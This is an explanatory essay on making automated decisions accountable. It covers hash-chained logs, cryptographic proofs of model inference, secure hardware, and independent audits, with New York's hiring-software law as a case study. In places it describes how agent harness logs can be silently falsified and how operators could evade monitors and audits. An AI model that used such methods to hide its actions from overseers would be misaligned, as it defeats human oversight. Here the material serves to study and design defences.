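Hash-chaining is the usual way to make a log tamper-evident, which means that people can detect later changes to it. A hash function turns any piece of data into a short fixed-length value, and with a good function nobody can find different data that give the same value. In a chained log, each entry's hash covers both the entry and the hash before it:

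hᵢ = H(eᵢ, hᵢ₋₁)

where eᵢ is the entry, hᵢ₋₁ the previous hash and H the hash function. A toy function shows the effect. Multiply the previous hash by 31, add the new score, and keep the last three digits. Suppose the lender refused the applicant with 612 points while the old cut-off of 600 still applied, so that she should have had the loan. Somebody later changes her score to 592 to make the refusal look correct.

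| Entry | Score | Original hash | Score after the change | Recalculated hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 612 | 612 | 592 | 592 |
| 2 | 655 | 627 | 655 | 007 |
| 3 | 701 | 138 | 701 | 918 |

Only the first score is different, but every hash after it is different too. An inspector who recalculates the chain finds that the stored hashes no longer fit the scores. (Anyone could outwit this toy function. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, whose values are 256 bits long.)

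A lender that controls the whole log can get round this by replacing the stored hashes with the recalculated ones, which makes the chain 592, 007, 918 consistent. A digital signature does not prevent this if the lender holds the signing key, because it can sign the new version too. The defence is to give an outsider a recent hash. A regulator who received "138" on Friday evening needs only that number to detect the change on Monday, when the chain ends in 918. The number protects only the entries up to Friday's last one, so the lender can still rewrite anything it has added since.

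The chain's other limit is harder to deal with. It protects the entries in the log, but it can't show that an event was never logged. Uber told the NTSB that managers made random spot checks of the videos of its test drivers, but it kept a record only when a check found a violation. It therefore could not document how often the checks took place, and cryptography could not have supplied the missing records.

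Dai and colleagues demonstrated this limit by experiment. An agent's log usually comes from its harness, the program that passes messages between the language model and its tools. The researchers added a hash chain to one harness, then altered the harness to write false records as it ran. In fourteen runs it left out a reply from the model, and in another fourteen it inserted a sentence the model had never produced. The chain verified in all 28 runs. Logs can also omit events without any sabotage. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, accepts one tool call at a time, and when a model sent several together, it rejected them and recorded neither the calls nor the rejection. For this and one similar reason, the logs of 19 out of 28 runs were missing calls the model had made, yet each log appeared complete.

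### Who writes the record

An agent's log is therefore most useful alongside a record that somebody else wrote. In Zhao's invented case of the email to a press address, the agent writes its own log, the firm's identity team runs the server that records grants, and the IT department runs the mail gateway that records deliveries. Anyone who read only the agent's log would see the confirmation from the chat window and probably conclude that a person had approved the email, as the firm claims always happens. Only the server's log shows that no grant covered it.

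For another email, sent two days earlier, the records match. The server recorded a user's approval at 10:02:11 for one recipient and one file, which it identified by its hash. Four seconds later, the gateway recorded the delivery to that recipient and calculated the same hash from the attachment. For a third email, the server's log for the relevant hour was lost when the firm moved its storage. No surviving record contains an approval, but a user may have given one, so Zhao counts the case as undecidable rather than as a violation.

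Zhao also proves that an agent's own log can never be enough to support a claim like the firm's. In one possible month, the agent sends two emails, both with grants, and logs both. In another, it sends the same two and a third without a grant, but leaves the third out of its log. The two logs are identical, so any rule that uses only the log must give the same answer for both months. "Supported" would be wrong in the second month and "contradicted" would be wrong in the first, so the only safe answer is "undecidable". Signatures and hash chains make no difference, because they cover the same two entries in each case.

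The proof assumes that the agent can leave things out, which the SWE-agent logs show is realistic. The remedy requires a second writer that is accurate and outside the agent's control. The invented case is weaker than it looks because the firm owns both the server and the gateway. They would expose a faulty agent or a careless team, but an outsider who suspects the firm's management would still be relying on records that management could alter or withhold.

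In another test, Dai and colleagues found that a second record made altered logs much easier to detect. They made one careful change to each of 115 logs and asked readers to identify the altered ones. The most cautious of their three language models caught 49% of the altered logs and wrongly flagged 5% of the clean ones. Panels of three people, deciding by majority, caught 37% and wrongly flagged 10%. The researchers also kept a ledger outside the harness that recorded what passed between the harness and the model. When they compared ledger and log on a fresh set of runs, with rules fixed in advance, they detected 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean logs. However, the ledger ran in their own test environment, and in ordinary use somebody would have to operate it and be trusted to do so.

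### Privacy and storage

A lender can store its records cheaply. If one scoring record takes up a kilobyte, a million applications fill a gigabyte, and a SHA-256 hash adds 32 bytes to each. Sensor data takes up far more space. Uber's driving system used eleven cameras. At a modest five megabits per second each, they would produce about 25 gigabytes an hour, and the forty test cars that Uber kept in Tempe would fill about eight terabytes in an eight-hour day. An operator that wants to rerun old decisions must also keep every version of the software that made them.

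The loss of privacy is the more serious drawback. The camera inside the Uber car filmed the employee for the whole trip, which let the NTSB calculate that she had spent 34% of her driving time looking down. The outside cameras recorded everyone on the street. An agent's log raises the same problem in an office, since a full log includes the customer records the agent read and the emails it wrote. Cobbe and colleagues warn against recording everything, both for this reason and because a reviewer can miss the relevant entry among thousands of others. They would keep what a likely reviewer needs, in a form that the reviewer can understand.

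Zhao similarly recommends that a second record hold only the fields needed to test the claim, with limits on who can see it and for how long. The gateway in the email case does this by storing a hash of each attachment instead of a copy, which is enough to show that two files are the same. But someone has to predict what investigators will ask. A lender that keeps the 12 points for residence and discards the dates behind them can show that it added up the score correctly, but not that the applicant had lived at the address for three years.

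Data-protection law may also require the operator to delete what an investigator would later want, and deleting an entry from a hash-chained log breaks the chain. An operator can avoid the break by storing the personal data elsewhere and putting only its hash in the chain. The chain then still verifies after the data is deleted, but nobody can read what the entry recorded. Nian and colleagues acknowledge the conflict between detailed records and the GDPR's principle of keeping no more personal data than necessary. They list redaction, restricted access and cryptographic methods as possible answers, but do not establish which of them would leave a record good enough for an audit.

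## The case for mathematical proof that the rules were followed

An investigator who reads a lender's log also sees the applicants' finances and the lender's formula. With cryptography, the lender can instead prove to outsiders that it applied one fixed rule to everyone, while keeping the rule and the data secret.

*Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) argues for using such proofs on automated decisions. It responds to legal scholars who wanted organisations to be open about how their systems work, which in its simplest form means publishing the source code. The paper argues that publishing the code is often neither necessary nor sufficient. Even experts struggle to predict what a program will do from its code, and if a system learned its rule from data, the code contains only the learning method. Publishing a rule also doesn't show that anyone applied it. A traveller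 pulled aside by airport staff can read the whole selection program and still wonder whether an officer picked her on a whim. Publication can also do harm, because tax cheats who know which entries trigger an audit will avoid those entries.

Kroll and colleagues want operators to show *procedural regularity* instead, meaning that they made their decisions under "an announced set of rules consistently applied in each case". They take the idea from the American principle of due process and divide it into four guarantees. The operator uses the same rule for every decision. It fixes and records the rule before knowing whom it will affect. Anyone who has the rule and the inputs can reproduce the decision. If chance plays a part, no interested party controls the random inputs.

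### The visa lottery

Their main example is the Diversity Visa Lottery, through which the US State Department gave 50,000 permanent-resident visas a year to people from countries with few recent immigrants. The department put the applicants from each of six regions in random order and accepted them from the top until it had filled the region's quota. Some applicants suspected it of favouring people who had secretly helped the US government, which put winners at risk of reprisals. In the 2012 lottery, programming errors led the department to announce incorrect results.

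Full disclosure would not have settled the doubts. The software took its random numbers from the computer's operating system, so a second run on the same applications would have picked different winners. The department also could not publish the applications, because many people did not want others to know they had applied.

Kroll and colleagues propose that the department publish a commitment to its software well before the draw, and another to the applications. A commitment is a short value that fixes a document without revealing it. The department would then choose a random number, the seed, at a public ceremony or together with outside organisations, and the software would compute the entire ranking from the seed. The department would then publish a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a computation is correct and reveals nothing else about it. An official who wanted to help a friend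 could no longer rerun the draw until the friend's name came up. Kroll and colleagues concede that the department could still add invented applicants and give their places to anyone it liked. Preventing this is technically difficult, and they point to research on secure voting for possible methods.

### The protocol on a loan application

The lender can commit to a document by joining it to a long random number, called the opening key, and hashing the two together. Nobody can work back from the hash to the document, and the lender cannot find a different document that gives the same hash. If the lender left out the key, someone could easily guess the applicants' data. If incomes run from 0 to 200 thousand euros, residence from 0 to 50 years and missed payments from 0 to 20, there are about 215,000 possible files, and a laptop can hash them all almost instantly to see which one matches.

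With that tool, the lender would proceed as follows:

1. In January, before it receives any applications, it publishes A, a commitment to its formula and its cut-off of 620, in a newspaper or another place that gives A a reliable date.
2. When it decides an application, it publishes B, a commitment to the inputs (an income of 40, three years, one missed payment), and C, a commitment to the result (612, refused).
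3. It adds a zero-knowledge proof that the formula in A, applied to the inputs in B, gives the result in C.

The applicant receives the opening keys for B and C. She can see which inputs the lender used, so she may notice another customer's missed payment among them. She also learns that her 612 came from the rule fixed in January, but not what the rule is.

The regulator can confirm that every decision that year refers to the same A, without seeing any applicant's data. If the lender raised its cut-off in the spring, the regulator will find a new commitment dated that spring. In a dispute, the regulator or a court can order the lender to open the commitments. A lender that refuses, or claims to have lost the keys, has shown that it misbehaved, though not how. Kroll and colleagues suggest that the authority could then assume the worst about what the lender did, as American courts may when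 a party destroys evidence.

The lender can answer the accusation that it made an exception, but it learns nothing new about anyone. In return, it can no longer change its rule unnoticed.

Revealing applicants' scores can expose the formula. It contains four unknown numbers (500, 3, 4 and −20), so four applicants who compare their inputs and scores can usually solve for all of them. A lender that wants to protect its formula would therefore reveal only the word "refused", not the score. It must also set up the scheme in advance, because a lender that published no commitment in January cannot prove in June which formula it used in March.

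### How a short check can be enough

Many proof systems for neural networks use the *sumcheck protocol* to check a sum without redoing it. The checker asks about randomly chosen points, so the prover cannot prepare the answers in advance. A sum of 2ⁿ terms takes n rounds, so the applicant's score, which has four terms, takes two rounds.

The lender first places the four terms at the corners of a square, so that f(0,0) = 500, f(0,1) = 120, f(1,0) = 12 and f(1,1) = −20. One simple formula passes through all four corners and also has a value everywhere else:

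f(x, y) = 500(1 − x)(1 − y) + 120(1 − x)y + 12x(1 − y) − 20xy

In round one, the lender adds f(x, 0) and f(x, 1) and sends the result, the line 620 − 628x. The checker puts in x = 0 and x = 1, gets 620 and −8, and confirms that they add up to 612. She then picks a random x, say 3, where the line has the value −1,264.

In round two, the lender keeps x at 3 and sends the line −964 + 664y. Its values at 0 and 1 are −964 and −300, which add up to −1,264, as they should. The checker picks a random y, say 5, and gets 2,356. The lender then opens its commitment to the four terms at the single point (3, 5), which shows that f(3, 5) is also 2,356.

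Suppose the lender had claimed a score of 622. It would have to start with a false line, such as 630 − 638x. Two different straight lines meet at most once, and this one meets the true line only at x = 1. At x = 3 its value is −1,284 instead of −1,264, so the lender must send another false line in round two. The last step exposes the false claim unless the checker happened to pick a point where the false and true lines meet. In real systems, the checker picks from so many numbers that this practically never happens.

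The method saves no work for four terms, but a billion terms need only 30 rounds. The two lines reveal something about the terms, so a zero-knowledge version masks the lines with random numbers. The lender must separately prove that each term is right, for example that 120 is its secret weight multiplied by the committed income.

### Proving what a neural network computed

The lender's formula has three multiplications, but a large neural network needs billions for each word it writes. The prover must account for every intermediate value, so proving the network's output takes far longer. Proofs are also slow, according to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026), because AI chips get their speed from 8-bit and 16-bit numbers, whereas proofs use numbers of between 31 and about 256 bits.

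Until recently, proofs took too much computation for ordinary use with language models. *DiFR* (2025) cites a system that needed about 2,646 seconds per token (a word or part of a word) for a model with 7 billion parameters. It also repeats an estimate that zkLLM (2024) would need 41 days to prove a 2,000-token reply from a model with 13 billion parameters. That estimate assumes a new commitment and proof for every token, which recent systems avoid by proving a whole reply at once.

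Solberg (2026) presents one of them in *Sable* and compares it with FlashProve, a system from the AI company Anthropic. The table compares both with zkLLM, using timings from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026). The machines and settings differ, so the figures indicate only rough magnitudes.

| System | Parameters in the model | Proving time | Proof size | Checking time | Hides the model? |
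|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 7 billion | 388 s for one run | 183 kB | 2.4 s | Yes |
| Sable | 32 billion | 92.5 s for 4,096 tokens | 134.8 MiB | 19 s | No |
| FlashProve | 400.7 billion, of which each token uses 16.15 billion | About 9 s per 1,024 tokens, in batches of 24 | 18.8 MB | – | Yes |

A Sable proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model. That is a lot of extra time for a chatbot, but the proof costs 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens, or $64,000 for a million loan applications of that length. For a small model, the overhead hardly matters. *Jolt Atlas* (2026) reports that a laptop took 14 seconds to prove a run of a network with 250,000 parameters and half a second to check the proof. At that speed, one laptop could prove about 6,000 decisions a day.

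*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey from June, still described such systems as early-stage infrastructure rather than a replacement for ordinary model serving. The newer systems have gaps that matter for decisions. Sable isn't zero-knowledge, and its proofs would reveal a secret model's parameters after about 20,000 uses, so Solberg intends it for auditors of openly published models. FlashProve hides the model, but by default it proves only one token, the most probable one after a given text. That may be enough if the model reads an applicant's documents and answers "approve" or "refuse", but it covers little of an email that an agent writes.

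Because a language model picks its words partly at random, an operator could also rerun an application until it got the answer it wanted. If a model refuses an applicant in 30% of runs, five attempts give an 83% chance of at least one refusal. Like the reformed visa lottery, Sable deals with this by deriving the random choices from a seed that the operator does not control. FlashProve does not check random choices.

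Another difficulty is that these proofs apply to a converted version of the model. Language models normally use floating-point arithmetic, whose rounding can vary between runs, so the developers first convert them to whole-number arithmetic. In Solberg's test on Wikipedia text, the converted 32-billion-parameter model had the same most probable next token as the original at 86.3% of positions. A proof about the converted version therefore does not verify a decision made with the original, and a lender would have to use the converted version for its decisions as well. Converting two newer models lowered their scores on standard tests of knowledge and arithmetic by less than two percentage points.

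*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) proposes leaving the original model unchanged and proving only a random sample of its computing steps. If half the work is wrong, each sampled step has an even chance of exposing it, so the chance that 105 sampled steps all miss it is 2⁻¹⁰⁵. A dishonest provider could try again with new random choices, but its chance of success would stay below 2⁻⁴⁰ even after 2⁶⁴ attempts. This guarantee does not cover a provider that skips slightly less than half the work. Lowering the threshold to a tenth of the work takes more than six times as many samples.

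### Secure hardware and statistical checks

With secure hardware, the operator can run the model almost as fast as usual. A processor with a protected area, known as a trusted execution environment, hashes the software that the operator loads and signs the hash with a key that the manufacturer built into the chip. An outsider who checks this signature, called an attestation, learns which program produced the answer. She must trust the manufacturer's keys and firmware, and that nobody can extract the chip's secrets by measuring its timing or power use, for example. For a refused loan applicant, this is still considerably better than trusting the lender, because the chip's manufacturer has no stake in her loan. Song objects that secure hardware limits the operator to particular processors, which excludes Google's TPUs, among others.

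An outsider who is allowed to hold the model's parameters can check its output by running the model again. *Agree on the Model, Verify the Inference* (2026) compared this with mathematical proof for one block of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. Generating the proof took 41 seconds and checking it took 0.18 seconds, but a checker with the parameters could recompute the block in 0.09 seconds.

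Statistical checks use such reruns. The provider supplies a fingerprint of the model's intermediate values, or the seed it used, and the checker compares her own run with the provider's. Honest runs differ slightly because of rounding, so she accepts small differences and treats large ones as evidence that the provider used another model. This takes little computation, but as Xia and colleagues point out, it gives a statistical guarantee rather than a cryptographic one.

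The checker needs the model's parameters, the full text it received and the seed. Song notes that a customer of a closed model never has them. The refused applicant would therefore have to trust someone who does, and trust that this person checked her case. Suppose a provider secretly uses a cheaper model for 1% of applications, and a checker with a perfect test examines 50 at random. The checker has a 39% chance of finding at least one substitution. If the provider does it for 10% of applications, the chance rises to 99.5%. Sampling is therefore good at detecting frequent substitution, but an applicant whose case is not in the sample learns little about her own refusal.

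A lighter form of proof falls between these methods. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, the provider commits to all of the model's intermediate values, then reveals only those along a path through the network. For the 7-billion-parameter model that took zkLLM 388 seconds, committing took 5.8 milliseconds and checking took 12 milliseconds. The revealed data came to about 3.4 MB and included some of the model's parameters, so the provider cannot keep the model entirely secret.

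### True inputs and lawful rules

A hash-chained log can preserve a wrong score, whereas the lender's proof rules out any score that the committed formula does not give. But neither the proof nor a recalculation of the score can show that a missed payment belongs to another customer.

The credit agency could sign each payment record, and the lender could prove that its inputs carried the agency's signature. This would stop the lender from inventing a missed payment, but it would not stop the agency from recording one against the wrong person. AI agents have a similar problem with the tools they use. Song's guarantee does not cover whether the information outside tools return is true, so an agent that acts on a false database entry can still have a valid proof.

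A valid proof also does not make the rule lawful. Kroll and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest extending the proofs to some legal requirements. For example, a proof could show that an applicant's credit score would have been the same if their gender had been different. The lender's formula passes that test because gender is not one of its inputs. But the points it gives for residence could still lead to approval rates of 60% for a minority and 80% for everyone else.

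Kim (2017), in *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination*, bases her reply to Kroll and colleagues on cases of this kind. She argues that bias often comes from broader social processes and not from the code, so technical tools alone cannot prevent discriminatory outcomes. Her disagreement with them is limited, since they also want authorities to be able to review fairness after the event, and their methods could help. The lender could use its committed results to prove that the ratio between the two approval rates is 75% without disclosing anyone's file, provided it had recorded each applicant's ethnic group. A court would still have to decide whether that ratio was lawful.

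When a model has learned its rule from data, a proof also does not reveal the reasons for its decisions. Suppose a language model refuses an applicant partly because of the spelling in her letter. The proof would confirm that the billions of multiplications that led to "refuse" were done correctly, but it would not show that her spelling counted against her.

### One audit for many decisions

Supporters of proofs can reply that an auditor could examine the rule once, on behalf of everyone. She would read the lender's formula in confidence and publish her findings with the commitment A. Any applicant whose decision came with a proof against A would then know that the findings applied to the rule used in that decision.

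Without such a link, an audit covers only the version that the auditor saw. Kroll and colleagues give the example of American voting machines, where many jurisdictions replaced the certified software with updated, uncertified versions because they wanted new functions or corrections. The link need not require much computation. According to *zkLLMPoT* (2026), a provider computes the commitment to a released model once and can reuse it in later audits.

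This works well for the lender's formula, because the auditor can quickly see that it does not use sex or ethnic origin, and that finding holds for every applicant. If a model has billions of learned parameters, she must rely on tests instead. The commitment then guarantees that nobody has changed the model since she tested it, but not that the model treats other applicants as it treated her test cases. After each retraining, the provider must make a new commitment and the auditor must repeat her tests.

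Some findings also depend on who applies. If the lender opens a branch in a district where many minority tenants move every year, the ratio of approval rates may fall from 75% to 60%, although the formula and the commitment are unchanged and every proof is still valid.

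## The case for independent audit

Supporters of independent audit argue that some problems are visible only across many decisions. For example, nobody can tell from a single refusal that the lender's new branch has lowered the ratio of approval rates. They add that most people never learn that a decision about them was wrong.

A job applicant rejected by a screening program may get a standard email or nothing at all, and she can't compare her application with those that passed, so she is unlikely to complain. New York City relied on complaints to enforce its law on hiring software, and when Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) published *Null Compliance*, a study of that law, they knew of no complaints. An auditor can investigate without one. She can pick cases at random, including those that nobody has questioned, and spend weeks examining a system that an applicant encounters for a few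 minutes.

An independent auditor can read material that a company has good reason to keep secret. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) compare this role to that of a financial auditor, who reads confidential accounts and publishes a conclusion that outsiders can rely on. They argue that companies cannot earn outsiders' trust through openness alone, because many of the relevant details are legitimately confidential and take an expert to interpret.

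### What a sample can establish

Suppose the lender made 100,000 decisions last year. An auditor checks 300 of them, chosen at random, and finds no error. If the true error rate were 1%, each decision would have a 99% chance of being right, and the chance that all 300 were right would be

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049

or just under 5%. She can therefore say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%. (As a rule of thumb, the limit is 3 divided by the number of decisions checked.) But 1% of 100,000 is 1,000, so the lender may have made almost 1,000 wrong decisions despite the spotless sample. To bring the limit down to 100 wrong decisions, she would have to check about 3,000, and to bring it down to ten, more than 25,000.

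The result does not show whether any one applicant is among the 1,000. It also covers only errors that the auditor can recognise, and recalculating the scores would not reveal that a missed payment belonged to another customer. She must draw the sample herself, because the lender could choose 300 files without errors.

An auditor may need more cases than expected to establish the size of a difference between groups. In the earlier example, the lender approved 60% of 250 minority applicants and 80% of 750 others, a ratio of 75%. If those 1,000 people are a random sample from a much larger number, the 95% range for the true ratio is about 67% to 83%. The auditor can be confident that the lender approves minority applicants less often, but not that the ratio is below the 80% threshold. She would need about 2,800 applications with the same approval rates to establish that. If the lender gives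 her the outcome of every application for the year, she can calculate that year's ratio exactly.

### Who audits, and what they examine

A lender's own audit department can see everything and raise problems before a system goes into use. But Verma and colleagues report that outsiders do not regard internal audits as credible, partly because firms rarely share the results. In *Auditing AI Behavior*, Diakopoulos (2026) suggests using the word "evaluation" rather than "audit" when a product team checks its own work. He thinks the value of other internal audits depends on the power and independence of the department that conducts them.

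An outside contractor is more independent, but the lender chooses and pays it and may control what it can see and publish. A newsroom or a university group owes the lender nothing, but may have to work from public information. The term "third party" could mean any of these. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) applies it to anyone outside the team that designs, develops and deploys the system, so a bank's internal audit department might qualify. New York's law on hiring software requires an auditor with no financial stake in the employer or in the outcome, although the employer still hires the auditor.

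Audits also differ in what they examine. Kim and colleagues adopt the researcher Jakob Mökander's distinction between process audits, which examine a company's governance and quality management, and technology-oriented audits, which examine the properties of the system itself. In a process audit of the lender, auditors would ask who raised the cut-off to 620, who approved the change, and whether loan officers really review applications that narrowly miss it. In a technology-oriented audit, they would run applications through the formula and compare the results. A lender with exemplary procedures can still have an approval ratio of 75%, while another may have a ratio of 95% by luck and no procedure that would alert it if the ratio fell.

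*AI Audit-Washing and Accountability*, a German Marshall Fund paper by Goodman and Tréhu, describes a review of procedures that missed the real problems. When the US Federal Trade Commission settles a privacy case, it often requires the company to obtain an outside assessment of its privacy programme. Such an assessment measures the company against its own goals. Google submitted one that suggested perfect compliance, although it had lost several court rulings during the same period, some of which suggested it had broken federal wiretapping law.

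Kim and colleagues want reviewers to combine both approaches, and wrote interview questions and a scoring grid to help them do it. They tried these on a program that labels business documents for a large company and on one that a public agency uses to allocate housing assistance, and then interviewed six experts. The method revealed problems specific to each system. The researchers do not claim to have shown that better procedures lead to better decisions, which would take long studies of many organisations.

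### What an auditor can see

An auditor with black-box access can send inputs to a system and read its outputs, but cannot look inside. She can still learn a good deal about the lender's formula. For example, she can submit an invented applicant twice, changing only the years at the address from three to five, and see the score rise by eight points. If the system returns only "approved" or "refused", she can raise the income in small steps until the answer changes. But invented applicants do not show her what happens to real ones. She cannot calculate the approval ratio unless she knows how long people in each group stay at one address.

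An auditor with white-box access has the model's parameters, so she can also alter the model. Diakopoulos, drawing on work by Casper and colleagues (2024), gives the example of a language model that its developer has trained to refuse certain requests. The auditor can train it a little further and see whether it still refuses. With black-box access, she could only try many different requests and hope that one gets past the safeguards.

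Casper and colleagues call access to the material around a model, such as its training data, "outside-the-box" access. If the lender trained its model on past loans, the data might show that it had rarely lent in some districts, which an auditor could not learn from the parameters alone. Brundage and colleagues add incident reports, meeting notes, decision logs and staff interviews to this material. An auditor would need such records to discover that a company had run a fairness test five times and reported only the best result.

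An auditor may need access to more than one company. Most employers in New York rent their hiring software, and Wright and colleagues note that neither the employer nor its auditor can usually see the supplier's model or training data. Regulators can sometimes compel access, but otherwise the auditor sees only what each company agrees to show. Companies worry that auditors will leak their secrets, so some tests take place in protected computing environments. OpenMined, which develops privacy software, tried this with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, but so far only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

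### Four levels of assurance

Readers of an audit need to know how far to trust it. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models. Each level requires more access than the one below it and relies less on the company's own statements.

| Level | Time and access | Can detect | Can miss | Rough cost |
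|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of one system, and some internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policy and documents | Gaps between documents and practice; anything the company hides | $300,000–600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Several months or more; some view of the internals, samples of test logs, safety documents, staff interviews | Negligence; a choice of only the favourable test results | Problems in areas outside the sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
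| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to all models, training data and internal messages about safety | Most concealment; large secret training runs | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion between several parties | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and unannounced inspections as well | Deliberate deception, including fairly small secret training runs | Methods of evasion that nobody foresaw | Several million dollars a year |

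"Frontier AI Auditing" recommends AI Assurance Level 1 (AAL-1) as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. It describes AAL-3 as very difficult at best and AAL-4 as not yet feasible as of January 2026. Auditors at the two recommended levels largely assume that the company is honest, so a determined fraud could succeed.

Brundage and colleagues also argue that auditors should assess the whole company, because an accurate audit of one system can still mislead people about the risks. The company may have other models that the auditor never saw, including some that only its own staff use. It may change a filter or connect a new tool to a model after the audit. Parts that are harmless alone can be dangerous together, and anyone who steals a model's parameters can run it without the safeguards the auditor tested. Brundage and colleagues therefore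 want auditors to state their assumptions, and each audit to expire when those assumptions no longer hold. By that standard, an audit of the lender's formula would have expired in the spring, when the cut-off rose from 600 to 620.

The four levels rest on auditors' judgement rather than on a calculation like the one for the 300 decisions. "High assurance" means that a competent auditor with a certain amount of access thinks a conclusion is highly likely to be true, and nobody yet has a record of AAL-3 audits to compare with what later came to light. Several contributors work at organisations that already test AI systems, including METR and Apollo Research, so they know the work first-hand but also have a stake in more of it being done.

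### New York's Local Law 144

New York City has required independent audits of some hiring software since July 2023. Under Local Law 144, an employer that uses such a tool must have an independent auditor test it every year for differences by sex and race, publish a summary of the results on its website, and tell applicants that it uses the tool. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

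The auditor's main task is to calculate an impact ratio for each group, which is the group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group. This measure comes from the US hiring guidelines. As *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) points out, the law does not require any action on a low ratio. An employer could publish a ratio of 30% and keep using the tool, although it might face a claim under other discrimination laws.

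Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers in late 2023, for up to half an hour each. The students and a follow-up survey of employers found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Of the 267 employers with open jobs in the city, 14 had published an audit.

These figures do not show that the other employers broke the law. The law covers a tool only if its output replaces human judgement, overrules it or counts for more than any other factor. Each employer decides for itself whether its tool meets this test, and two employers with identical software can honestly reach different answers. An employer that has published no audit may use no such tool, may never have heard of the law, or may have ordered an audit and hidden the result. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance", because an outsider can count the employers that comply but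 not those that don't. Of 26 employers that answered their questions, 23 said that the law did not apply to them.

The published results were also suspiciously good. Only nine of 386 impact ratios were below 80%, although auditors told another research team that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that level. Some auditors said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. One employer took its report down before the study began, and an archived copy shows ratios below 80% for two groups. Employers have a financial reason to withhold audit results, since a year of the highest daily fine comes to $547,500 and a discrimination case can cost much more.

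Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, later collected every audit they could find up to November 2024. Of the 116 audits they found, in 44 reports, 53% contained at least one ratio below 80%. Part of the difference from the earlier finding arises because one audit contains many ratios, and a single low one puts it among the 53%. Their collection was also larger and more recent.

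In 83% of the audits, the auditor did not know the race or sex of some applicants. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, a ratio of 90%, and 40 more applicants did not state their sex. If all 40 were women and the tool rejected them, it selected 45 of 140 women, or 32%, and the ratio falls to 64%. If it selected all 40, the women's rate rises to 61%, higher than the men's. Gerchick and colleagues calculated the lowest and highest possible ratios wherever an audit disclosed how many applicants had missing data, and found that 70% of the ratios could be below 80%. They concede that these applicants are unlikely to all come from one group. If they were distributed like the known applicants, 28% of the ratios could be below 80%.

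Some audits followed the law's method but measured the wrong thing. For tools that give scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women do, but the employer interviews only the top 20 applicants, 16 men and 4 women. The audit reports a perfect ratio, although women are interviewed at 25% of the rate for men. An employer can also rely on an audit that pools data from several companies, so the published figures may include few or none of its own decisions. One audit used applicant scores from a random-number generator. In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur (2024) trace such problems to the law's rules, which let auditors decide how to get access to a system, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

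The city did little to correct this. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the first two years of enforcement, summarised in the law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had checked 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff checked the same 32 and found at least 17 possible violations. They also called the city's information line to ask about hiring tools, and 75% of the calls never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer in question.

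People disagree about how much more the department could have done. Wright and colleagues write that the law gives the department no power to investigate on its own initiative, but the Comptroller found that the law allows proactive enforcement, according to Timko and Schmidt. (Timko and Schmidt write for DCI Consulting, which sells these audits and produced a fifth of the reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected.) The city also has trouble keeping track of its own software. It relies on its agencies to report which AI tools they use, according to a City & State (2026) article on another of the Comptroller's reports.

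### Illinois and the proposals that followed

New York's experience is evidence against the design of its law more than against audits themselves. About half of the audits that employers published contained a low ratio, which no applicant could have found from her own rejection. The main failures were that employers could decide whether the law applied to them, could hide bad results at little risk, and were seldom checked.

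Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which the governor signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of frontier developers. The frontier laws of California and New York State have no such requirement, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The audit requirement applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, a test that leaves much less to interpretation than whether a tool "substantially assists" a decision.

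According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the audits start on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first meets the conditions. The auditor must be independent and suitably experienced, and the developer must provide all the material the auditor needs. In return, the auditor must follow the developer's security and confidentiality rules (DLA Piper, 2026). The act also has rules on publishing the results, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. Only the state's attorney general can enforce it. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* gives the maximum penalties as $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, which are small sums for companies of this size.

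The auditor will test whether the developer complies with the act's requirements for a "frontier AI framework", a document that explains how the developer assesses and limits catastrophic risks. The act lists the topics, but the developer writes the document, so one that promises little may find it easier to pass, much as a company can pass a privacy assessment that measures it against its own goals. The audits will also do little for someone refused a loan by a bank that uses one of these developers' models, because the act is about catastrophic risks.

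Two members of the US Congress, one from each party, have published a draft bill, the Great American AI Act. It would require large frontier developers to hire an independent verification organisation licensed and overseen by the federal government. Virginia has told its officials to study whether a similar scheme would work there.

### Audit-washing

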